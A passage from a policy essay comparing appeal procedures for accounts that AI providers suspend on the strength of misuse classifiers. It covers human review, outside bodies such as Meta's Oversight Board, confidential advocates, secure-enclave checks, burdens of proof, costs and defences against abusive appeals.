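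Only a court can force both the provider and the hospital to produce documents. That would help if the hospital refused to respond, but a firm losing $5,000 a day would lose $450,000 in a three-month case. Arbitration is usually quicker, and it keeps the hospital's network map out of a public file. But unlike the firm, which appears once, a provider with hundreds of cases gets to know the arbitrators and may hope to be assigned the same ones again.

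### What a human reviewer adds when the content is sealed

Suppose 100 suspended security firms appeal, and 80 of them are innocent. A reviewer who sees only "cyber abuse, high severity" for every firm can do no better than chance at telling which are innocent. The invented figures below compare that reviewer with two who have slightly more information. In the second row, the reviewer sees whether an account is more than a year old, which is true of 70% of the innocent firms and 20% of the guilty ones. In the third, the reviewer sees whether a client has confirmed the firm's work. Clients confirm the work of 95% of the innocent firms, and 5% of the guilty ones fake a confirmation.

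| What the reviewer does | Innocent firms restored | Guilty firms restored |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the signal and restores three firms in ten | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Restores every account more than a year old | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Calls the client and restores the firms it vouches for | 76 of 80 | 1 of 20 |

In the top row, 80% of the restored firms are innocent, the same share the reviewer started with. Looking at the signal therefore adds nothing, though a reviewer who makes a phone call adds a great deal. The one exception is someone who watches many signals at once, who may notice that 5,000 accounts have received the same label within an hour and stop a faulty batch before it spreads.

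In practice the reviewer would probably not restore three firms in ten. It is easiest to agree with the software when there is nothing else to go on, and experiments suggest that people do this even when they can see the evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the last 40 scans. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

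These radiologists could see the scan themselves, whereas someone reviewing a sealed account has only the automated suggestion. The reviewer is therefore probably at least as likely to be swayed by it, though mammography is very different from investigating misuse.

People may defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants given an algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those given an equivalent prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them wary of algorithms. If the finding holds for appeals, telling reviewers to distrust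 software will not help much, because they would defer just as readily to a colleague's note saying the user looks guilty.

Adding a person does not reliably improve on the machine either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate. A person should be better than the AI at establishing whether the hospital agreed to the test, provided that the person is allowed to ask.

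A provider can reduce deference by having the reviewer read the user's explanation and write down a view before seeing the flag's category, severity or score. It could also test its reviewers by working with customers whose work it has already verified to slip 50 appeals against known false flags into the queue. If reviewers uphold 45 of the 50 bans, the review is catching few mistakes, and the company should stop calling it a safeguard.

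### The Oversight Board's first account ban

Meta set up the Oversight Board as an outside body to review the company's decisions about individual posts. On 4 June 2026 the Board published its first decision on a banned account, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third attacked her with a sexual insult. Meta looked at these posts together only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. After a second round of complaints, it found the threats and permanently disabled the account.

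The account had almost enough strikes to trigger an automatic ban. Meta had already restricted it ten times in a year, but the restrictions only stopped the owner from broadcasting live. The Board upheld the ban because of the threats, but said this was not a general endorsement of how Meta bans people.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms. Most came from users who did not understand why they had lost their own accounts, or thought the reason was wrong. Some complained that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. These are the accounts of unhappy users, and nobody checked them, but they persuaded the Board to set out principles for the whole industry:

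- Users should be able to learn which rule they broke and what part automation played, even after they lose access.
- They should be able to give written reasons for an appeal.
- Companies should give priority to human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

The Board also rejected appeals that put a decision through the same automated process again, "expecting different results with the same inputs". The security firm would be in much the same position if a reviewer only reread the four words.

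Two of the Board's smaller suggestions would suit AI providers. Users could tag an appeal with the exception they rely on, such as news reporting or satire. An AI provider could offer tags such as "authorised security test", "fiction" and "my own device", and use them to send appeals to somebody who knows the field. The Board also thought Instagram needed a penalty between a ban on live broadcasts and permanent removal, such as a read-only account. A read-only Claude account would have let Belo's staff keep their conversation histories while Anthropic sorted out its mistake.

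In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta promised to implement the Oversight Board's decision before it was made. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta later welcomed the ruling, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and said it would publish initial responses after a review. Meta had already disabled the account, so the ruling required no further action on it. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations that Meta would have had to accept or refuse.

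The Board's model is poorly suited to private conversations. The Board could read the posts, describe them in public and invite anyone to comment. It withheld some details to protect the journalist, so a decision can be partly secret, but a decision in the security firm's case would have to withhold nearly everything. The journalist also knew about the threats and could tell the Board how they had affected her, whereas a hospital does not know when a criminal is using a chat with an AI model to explore its network.

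The Board is also slow, and it chooses which cases to hear. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), the Board selected this case on 20 January, so the decision took 135 days. At $5,000 a day, the security firm would have lost $675,000. The account holder never made a statement, because Meta itself had referred the case and the Board's current charter does not let banned users bring such appeals.

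Meta has since referred another ban to the Oversight Board. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) concerns an Instagram account that Meta disabled for its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. A human reviewer looked at the picture before the ban, and the account had posted nothing else. All the evidence fits on one screen, whereas a reviewer of the security firm's account might have to read 8,800 conversations.

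The Oversight Board may be more useful as a critic of the system than as a judge of single cases. After Meta wrongly removed the Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings, the Board (2026) asked why the account was not in a Meta programme that guarantees human review before a damaging decision. An AI provider could guarantee similar review for hospitals, emergency services and the firms that protect them. The risk is that only well-known customers would get a careful human check, while software decided all other cases.

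Abiri doubts that good procedure can justify a private company's power, and regards the Board as the leading example of a company imitating a court. For a suspended firm, it matters more that the Board is as slow as a court but cannot make the parties produce evidence.

### Appeals Centre Europe and decisions by default

Appeals Centre Europe is the closest existing equivalent to an outside tribunal for suspended accounts. It covers six social networks but no AI provider. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, over 12,000 of which fell within its scope, and made more than 10,200 decisions.

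| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The Appeals Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content, but that figure includes many complaints about harmful posts that a platform had left up. It accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspensions, received the content for fewer than 150, and overturned 35% of those. Platforms may have sent the cases they expected to win, which would make the real share of mistakes among disputed suspensions higher, but nobody can tell because the Centre examined fewer than 3% of the cases.

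The Centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension. Some platforms reply that they can't find it, and some send the user's profile description instead. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

A default win does not bind the platform, and the Centre often never learns whether the platform has acted on it. Of more than 1,000 decisions on posts reported by three civil society groups, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. In one successful appeal, TikTok sent the Centre the post behind a Romanian user's suspension for hate speech. The Centre found that the post had not broken the rule, and TikTok reported that it had implemented the decision. This outcome depended on TikTok both sharing the evidence and following the decision.

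An AI dispute body could not copy the default rule unchanged. The rule is fair to a social network, which has the post and chooses not to send it. But when customers store their own conversations, the provider has nothing to send, so a gang could win every appeal by withholding its records. Each side should bear the consequences of withholding what it controls. If the provider won't produce the record of the flag, or has deleted the classifier, the dispute body should lift the ban. If the suspended firm won't allow any reasonable check of its conversations, it should not win by default, though its refusal alone would not justify a permanent ban.

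The timetable would need to change as well, because OpenAI's encrypted records could expire during the 30 days the Centre waits for content. A body for AI accounts would need reviewers who can tell a penetration test from criminal hacking, which is a different skill from judging whether a post is hateful.

### An advocate for suspended users

Even with a good tribunal, the firm can't challenge a classifier it has never seen. An advocate could do so on the firm's behalf. Unlike a British special advocate, this advocate could stay in contact with the firm afterwards, because the firm already knows its own conversations.

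The advocate would work through a case roughly like this:

1. The provider gives the advocate the full record of the flag.
2. The advocate asks how often that version of the classifier has wrongly flagged penetration testers, and how the provider measured it.
3. The advocate runs the classifier on test conversations similar to the tester's, to see what sets it off.
4. The advocate talks to the firm, before and after all of this, about what the tester was doing and who can confirm it.
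5. The advocate puts the firm's case to the decider, in a closed session where it involves the classifier.

An advocate who handles many cases would also see patterns that no single client could. If 40 security firms lost their accounts in the same month after asking similar questions, the advocate could ask the decider to examine the fault once and restore all the accounts it had affected.

The advocate would have to withhold from the firm only the details that the provider may leave out of its notice, such as scores and thresholds. The advocate could discuss anything else, without the provider seeing the messages in advance. A careless question can still reveal something, since an attacker who is asked "Why did you phrase it like that?" learns which phrase to change. For the most dangerous categories, two people should therefore share the job. An engineer would test the classifier without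 ever meeting the client, and a lawyer would talk to the client without learning the threshold. The lawyer then couldn't leak the threshold, though the two might miss a connection that one person would have seen.

Confidentiality has to protect the client too. If the tester admits to straying onto a neighbouring network, the advocate should not be able to tell the provider. A lawyer should lead the work, because legal privilege is less likely to cover conversations with an engineer acting alone. A lawyer whose client confesses may still argue that the flag was unreliable, but she may not tell the decider that the hospital agreed if she knows it didn't.

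The provider should not choose the advocate for a particular case. A body in which customers and providers have equal votes could approve a panel of advocates, who would take cases in rotation. Each advocate would serve a fixed term, and the provider could not remove one for winning too often. The customer contract should guarantee the advocate's access, so that withdrawing it would break the provider's promise to every customer.

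Providers would have to pay for the advocates, since most suspended users can't, but they should pay into a common fund. The fund would pay advocates a salary, because a fee for each case would reward them for encouraging hopeless appeals and a bonus for each victory would reward them for believing guilty clients. If 1% of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 had gone to an advocate for eight hours each, the work would have taken about 40 people 800 hours apiece. At $200 an hour, it would have cost about $6.4 million, or 56 cents for each account Anthropic banned. Users in the other 99% of appeals would get no advocate, but they would benefit whenever an advocate found a fault in a classifier that had flagged them too.

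### Outsiders whom providers have already let in

Anthropic already gives outsiders comparable access, which weakens the objection providers may raise that they can't show such secrets to an outsider. In October 2026 it began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company has no veto over their conclusions. They study the risks of Anthropic's models and have nothing to do with banned accounts, but they see information that could help Anthropic's competitors, which is surely worth more than the threshold of one misuse classifier.

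The comparison isn't perfect, because METR reports to the public, while an advocate would talk daily to people the provider suspects of being attackers. That difference is a good reason to limit what the advocate may repeat, but a much weaker reason to refuse the advocate access.

METR's first weeks also show how a company can keep control without a veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. An advocate needs the same right. If the advocate can tell the decider that their best argument was redacted, the decider can demand to see it, and the client at least learns that the argument exists.

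Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can take back whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. But few people understand these systems well, and many of them know one another, so a ban on every friendship might leave no one to appoint.

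The rules for advocates can be strict about financial ties and require only disclosure of personal ones. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, which is a reasonable minimum for advocates too. An advocate should also not have worked for the provider or its competitors in the previous two years, or join any of them for two years afterwards. Advocates should declare friendships and former housemates in a statement that the client can read before accepting the advocate. An advocate who acts for the security firm must not advise the hospital, which may turn out to be the victim.

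OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already lists protocols for much of this, covering conflict disclosures, cool-off periods, dispute resolution and publication for the four organisations OpenAI is letting in. One of them, Transluce, describes its six-week on-site pilot to examine OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Six weeks may be enough to study a set of evaluations, but an advocate has to be available whenever an account is suspended, with access that doesn't need to be negotiated again for each case.

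## Complete appeal procedures compared

Suppose the provider suspends the hospital's security firm on the evening of Thursday 12 November and sends the notice that names requests 4417 and 6038. Both sides preserve their records at once. The firm loses $5,000 a day, and Monday's encrypted record will expire on 9 December unless the firm copies it. Four procedures could settle the case before then. Their times and costs are estimates that assume the hospital agreed in its contract to let the firm show its records in an appeal.

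### A written appeal with optional sharing

OpenAI leaves room for this procedure by letting customers share content when they appeal. It could work like this:

1. On Friday the firm sends a one-page explanation, the two requests with the patients' details blacked out, and Tuesday's exchange about the hospital's permission.
2. A reviewer who took no part in the suspension checks these passages against the hashes the provider stored.
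3. The reviewer looks up the hospital's number independently, calls, and asks whether the test covered this network on those dates.
4. The reviewer sends the firm a decision with reasons.

The hospital's answer matters most because it came from neither the firm nor the classifier. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for online moderators, says some companies design appeals to closely copy the first review. This makes the two reviews agree more often, but it also makes the second more likely to repeat the first's mistakes. The written appeal becomes such a copy if the firm shares nothing and the reviewer calls nobody. In November 2026, several ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes, according to *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026). The complaints are unconfirmed, but a reviewer could hardly have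 called a client in that time.

### Re-examination by a different model in a secure enclave

The firm may prefer that no outsider reads its records at all:

1. The provider loads a model from a different family than its classifier into an enclave. The firm's system checks the program and releases the key to the records.
2. The hospital sends the enclave its list of permitted network addresses.
3. The program checks the records against the hash chain, and the model looks for any other address.
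4. Both sides receive the answer "none", "some" or "cannot tell", with a digital signature.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a system that could produce this signature. The enclave signs a hash of the model and a hash of the private input. It then signs a third hash, which ties both of them to the model's instructions and its answer:

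$$\sigma_{\text{result}} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(\mathrm{Hash}(\pi, \sigma_{\text{input}}, \sigma_{\text{model}}, \text{output}), \text{nonce}\big)$$

Here *π* stands for the instructions. The nonce is a random number supplied by whoever is checking, so nobody can pass off an old result as new. An outside body could confirm, without reading the records, that this model gave this answer about them.

The provider should publish the approved versions of the program in advance. Otherwise, it could pick a harsher one after seeing who had appealed. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud service has a comparable public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, its instructions and the software that runs it.

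A model inside an enclave can still leak private text through its answers. Duddu and He therefore trained their models to resist this and used a second model to check each answer. They also padded every answer to the same length, because an observer could otherwise learn something from how long the model took. Limiting the answer to three fixed choices avoids most of these leaks. Their study did not cover attacks on the hardware, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several that researchers have demonstrated, including some that exploit cache timing and memory access patterns.

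Both papers cite tests in which running a model in an enclave reduced performance by no more than about 7%. If the firm's 1,600 conversations from that week average 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and the model costs $3 per million tokens, checking all of them would cost about $10.

### A confidential outside reviewer

1. The two sides choose a reviewer from a panel named in the contract, and the reviewer declares any conflicts of interest.
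2. The hospital confirms that this person may see its information.
3. The reviewer spends two days at the firm, reads the tester's 160 conversations from that week, samples the other testers' work and calls the hospital.
4. The reviewer sends both sides a finding, with reasons that leave out the clients' secrets.

This procedure handles ambiguous evidence best. If the tester asked on Wednesday how to destroy the hospital's backups, the reviewer could ask the tester why, then ask the hospital whether it had wanted to know if ransomware could reach them. A program in an enclave could only report the question. But a hospital lawyer who has never heard of the arrangement could take weeks to approve a reviewer.

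### A hearing with an advocate

A hearing makes sense when the dispute is about the classifier itself, or when the suspicion is too serious to settle on paper.

1. An independent decider receives the record of the flag while the firm's advocate prepares the case.
2. In an open session, the firm, the hospital and the provider answer questions.
3. In a closed session, the advocate questions the provider's engineers about the classifier.
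4. The decider gives the firm written reasons and puts any details that would help attackers in a separate document, which the firm doesn't receive.

If the advocate works 8 hours, the decider 12, and the provider's engineers and lawyers 20, the hearing costs $8,000 at $200 an hour.

| Procedure | Time, and the firm's loss | Cost | What the provider learns | What the firm learns | Likeliest failure |
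|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written appeal | 5 days, $25,000 | $400 | The passages the firm shares | Reasons | The firm shares too little and the reviewer trusts the flag |
| Enclave | 1 day, $5,000 | $10 | One answer | The same answer | "Cannot tell", or the classifier's mistake repeated |
| Outside reviewer | 10 days, $50,000 | $3,000 | A finding and short reasons | The same | The hospital is slow to agree |
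| Hearing | 21 days, $105,000 | $8,000 | What the firm says in the open session | Reasons, including how far to trust the classifier | The firm loses its clients before the decision |

Waiting costs the firm far more than any of the procedures would, so the firm should start with the enclave check and the written appeal on the same day. It should go on to an outside reviewer or a hearing only if those don't settle the matter.

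### Burden and standard of proof

The provider made the accusation, so it should have to prove that the firm broke a rule. The firm should only have to give a specific explanation and one reasonable way to check it. A security firm could perhaps prove its innocence with a contract and a client the provider can call, but a novelist who asked how malware works may have no document that proves theirs.

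How sure the provider must be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. As Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, puts it for social media, the pertinent questions are which error rates are reasonable and which errors to prefer. Let *p* be the probability that a user is guilty, *L* the loss to an innocent user from a restriction, and *D* the damage that the restriction prevents if the user is guilty. The restriction does more good than harm when

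$$p > \frac{L}{L + D}$$

| Ten-day restriction | *L* | *D* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a hobby account over spam | $50 | $20 | 71% |
| Suspending the security firm | $50,000 | $1 million | 4.8% |
| Refusing the firm help with attack techniques only | $10,000 | $1 million | 1% |
| Suspending a business over suspected weapons work | $50,000 | $1 billion | 0.005% |

In the earlier invented example, about 4.6% of the flags on penetration testers were correct. One such flag is not quite enough to justify fully suspending the firm, but it is easily enough to justify the narrower restriction if that restriction prevents the same damage.

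The formula is a poor guide to permanent bans. In the bottom row, it would let a provider ban 20,000 innocent businesses to stop one guilty one. A banned attacker can also open another account, so a permanent ban may prevent much less damage than *D*. Before banning a user permanently, the provider should have to show that a breach is more likely than not. If the user's livelihood depends on the account, the provider should need clear and convincing evidence, an American standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt".

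A high score should not make up for a missing step. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) describes software that proposes to disable an account because of repeated flags, a resemblance to known abuse and high confidence, although nobody has verified the context. A system that adds up these signals would disable the account. Lavi's rule requires every condition to be met before the system acts, so it would refer the case to a person or request more information.

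Lavi doesn't specify the conditions. Two sensible ones for a permanent ban are that the user received a notice they could answer and that evidence besides the flag supports the accusation. The conversations can be that evidence if somebody has examined them. Applying these conditions to temporary suspensions would be dangerous, because the provider would have to wait for context before stopping a suspected weapons maker.

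### What happens if nobody discloses anything

The provider should have 48 hours to give the decider its record of the flag and to point the firm to the conversations. The firm's deadline to choose a procedure, perhaps seven days, should start only after the provider has done both.

| | The firm offers a reasonable check | The firm refuses every reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| **The provider produces its record** | The decider weighs the evidence | The temporary restriction stays, but a permanent ban needs other evidence |
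| **The provider doesn't** | The provider restores the account | The provider restores the account, because it missed the first deadline |

A temporary restriction that never ends is in effect a permanent ban, so if the firm refuses every check, the decider should review the restriction every three months and lift it after a year without new evidence.

Even a hearing should end within 21 days of the suspension, which in this case is 3 December, six days before Monday's record expires. If the provider misses the final deadline, the account should reopen automatically unless the case involves suspected weapons work. In those cases, the decider could extend a restriction by two weeks at a time and would have to give reasons for each extension.

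### Access while the appeal is pending

An appeal shouldn't automatically lift a restriction, because attackers would then appeal just to regain access. But the provider can often narrow the restriction. If the firm labels each tester's requests with a code, the provider could suspend one tester and let the other nine keep working. It could also switch the firm to a weaker model, or refuse to help with attack techniques but still help with writing reports.

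Sharma reports that after the mistaken suspension in November 2026, Google said its standard approach to misuse of Gemini or its coding tool is to warn the user, then disable only that service. The Oversight Board thinks a long, fixed-term suspension may be more proportionate than a permanent ban for serious violations with mitigating factors.

Users should also be able to appeal before they lose anything. Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to break its rules and lets them contest the warning by email. For API customers, the warnings depend on how much suspect activity there is across the whole account. If the security firm received such a warning on Monday, it could explain its work to the provider that day and might never be suspended.

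### Remedies for a wrongful ban

If a suspension was mistaken, the provider should restore access, including the user's earlier conversation histories, settings and integrations. It should also delete the mistaken finding of a breach from the account's record, so that it doesn't count towards another ban. If the provider proves a breach, the user should still be able to export harmless data, such as a firm's old reports.

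A refund is fair but small. Eleven days of a $20 monthly subscription are worth about $7, whereas the security firm would lose $55,000 in that time. Providers are unlikely to accept unlimited liability for lost business, but they could agree to pay a fixed amount for each day they exceed a deadline, such as ten times the daily fee. A firm that pays $100 a day would then receive $1,000 for each late day, which wouldn't cover its losses but would give the provider a reason to hurry.

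One mistake can also close several accounts. Sharma describes a developer, Ed Andersen, who said Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income and removed his YouTube channel from the programme that pays video makers. In the case of the threatened journalist, Meta disabled other accounts linked to the same user. Some people told the Oversight Board that Meta had also closed their new accounts for breaking the rule against returning after a ban. If the first ban was wrong, the second accusation has no basis. The provider should therefore record every restriction that relied on a ban and, if it reverses the ban, lift those restrictions unless separate evidence supports them.

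The provider should also correct the classifier. *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, Verfassungsblog, 2024) suggests that after a wrongful account removal, a human supervisor should review and relabel the training examples that contributed to it. The provider should then search for other accounts that the same fault affected. It should retrain only on cases it has verified, because otherwise a gang that won appeals with forged permission letters could train the classifier to ignore real attacks.

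### What it would cost to review 398,000 appeals

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take 99,500 hours, which is 850 hours each for about 117 reviewers. Reviewing the previous half-year's 52,000 appeals would have taken only about 15 reviewers, so Anthropic would have had to find and train about a hundred more in six months. At $40 an hour, the 117 reviewers would cost about $4 million, or 35 cents for each account Anthropic banned.

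The security firm's appeal needs far more than fifteen minutes, while an appeal over a spammer's five-hundredth account needs less. Anthropic doesn't publish how many appeals of each kind it receives, so the figures below are invented, but they illustrate what happens if a provider sorts appeals by what is at stake.

| Kind of appeal | Appeals | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and accounts opened in bulk | 300,000 | Software, with a person spending 15 minutes on 2% of them | 1,500 |
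| Location, age or identity | 60,000 | 5 minutes with a document | 5,000 |
| Individuals accused of misuse | 34,000 | 45 minutes | 25,500 |
| Businesses and security researchers | 3,600 | 8 hours on average | 28,800 |
| Hearings, including all suspected weapons work | 400 | 40 hours | 16,000 |
| Total | 398,000 | | 76,800 |

This would take about 90 people instead of 117, but it would cost more because the last two groups need experts. At $200 an hour for the experts and $40 for everyone else, the total is about $10.2 million, or 90 cents per banned account. The extra $6.3 million would be worth spending if it got about 125 firms like the security firm back to work ten days sooner.

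Sorting creates new mistakes, such as putting a freelance programmer in the top row because their account resembles a spammer's. Griffin and Stallman think anyone who completely loses access to a service should be able to appeal to a person and have a real exchange with them, with narrow exceptions for cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. The top row should therefore cover only accounts that really seem to belong to a batch, and anyone in it should be able to ask for a person. If 30,000 people asked and each request took a reviewer five minutes, the provider would need three more reviewers.

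### Which procedure suits which case

| Case | First step | If that fails | Access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and fraud | Software rechecks billing and identity records | A person, on request | Data export only |
| Disputed security research | Written appeal, with a call to the client or proof of owning the device | Enclave check or outside reviewer | Everything except help with attacks |
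| Suspected biological weapons work | An independent person looks at the case within 72 hours | Hearing with an advocate | At most a weaker model |
| Business that depends on the account | Call to a named contact within hours | Outside reviewer | Everyone except the person under suspicion |

The researcher log4j waited 11 days to regain an account after reverse-engineering a television's software. A photograph of the television and a receipt might have settled the matter on the first day. Belo, with about 60 staff, needed someone at Anthropic it could call.

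Permission is much weaker evidence in a biological case. A laboratory may truthfully confirm that it employs a scientist who is misusing its name, so the hearing has to examine what the scientist asked the model and whether the approved project required it. If the scientist's conversations are in customer-held storage and the laboratory won't let anyone read them, the provider should keep the scientist off its most capable models.

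### Douek's case against individual appeals

Even a good set of procedures can leave a faulty classifier in place. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators wrongly treat moderation as a long series of small court cases. Platforms make so many decisions so quickly that giving each user more rights of appeal produces "accountability theatre". Talking to Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, Douek estimated that Facebook had made about 300,000 decisions to remove content since their conversation began. Douek wants lawmakers to concentrate on the choices a company makes before any case arises, such as how it designs its systems.

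If a fault wrongly suspended 50,000 accounts and they all appealed, Anthropic's hypothetical 117 reviewers would need more than three weeks to read the appeals at 15 minutes each, while an engineer who found the fault could restore all the accounts in an afternoon.

Douek also points out that appeals give a distorted picture of a company's mistakes. Meta's Oversight Board had received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted somebody else's taken down, but Douek saw no reason to think Facebook made 20 times as many mistakes in removing posts as in leaving them up. The imbalance is probably worse for AI providers, because an attacker's victims rarely know that a model was involved. A provider that adjusted its classifier only in response to successful appeals would gradually let more attackers through.

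Kate Klonick, a law professor who also studies moderation, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. She agrees that appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she argues that individual decisions are part of the system, so a systemic approach still needs them. She worries that if the systemic approach and individual decisions are presented as alternatives, users will lose protections that took years to win. She also doubts that audits and compliance reports will be more than a show of accountability, citing Ethan Bernstein's finding that people under closer observation may get better at hiding what they do.

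Audits also do very little for an individual user. If a provider banned 11.4 million accounts and audited 1,000 of them at random, the security firm would have one chance in 11,400 of being in the sample. The audit might lead to a better classifier months later, but the firm could be out of business by then.

Douek's argument is weaker for accounts than for the posts she mainly discusses. She told Hendrix that reconsidering a Facebook post six months later has little value because the world has moved on. But a user who gets an account back after six months still recovers their work. Douek later acknowledged, in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), that a body that decides individual cases has brought about meaningful reforms at Meta.

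Providers need both appeals and audits. After each successful appeal, the provider should search for similar flags. When an audit finds a fault, the provider should restore the affected accounts without waiting for their owners to appeal.

### Appeals that attackers file to delay or to probe

Under these rules, an attacker gains little by delaying, because the restriction stays in place during the appeal. However, an account reopens automatically if the provider misses a deadline, so a gang could try to cause missed deadlines by flooding the provider with appeals. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 appeals would occupy three reviewers for half a year. The provider should therefore group appeals that share payment details or wording and decide them together, and the decider should be able to suspend the deadlines during a flood. Griffin and Stallman similarly want platforms to assign data scientists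 and security staff to watch for organised misuse of complaints.

Probing is a more serious problem. A gang could appeal from 50 accounts with 50 different stories and see which worked. It would learn the most from a procedure that relies on the text alone, so the provider should limit enclave checks per user. A phone call to the client is much harder to probe, because the gang would have to recruit or impersonate a real hospital for each attempt.

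Some guilty users will still win their appeals, so the provider can watch restored accounts more closely for a few months, as long as it tells the users and follows the same privacy terms. It should allow a second appeal only if the user has new evidence. This would stop a gang from repeatedly reopening its case but let the firm whose client was on holiday during the first appeal return with the hospital's confirmation.
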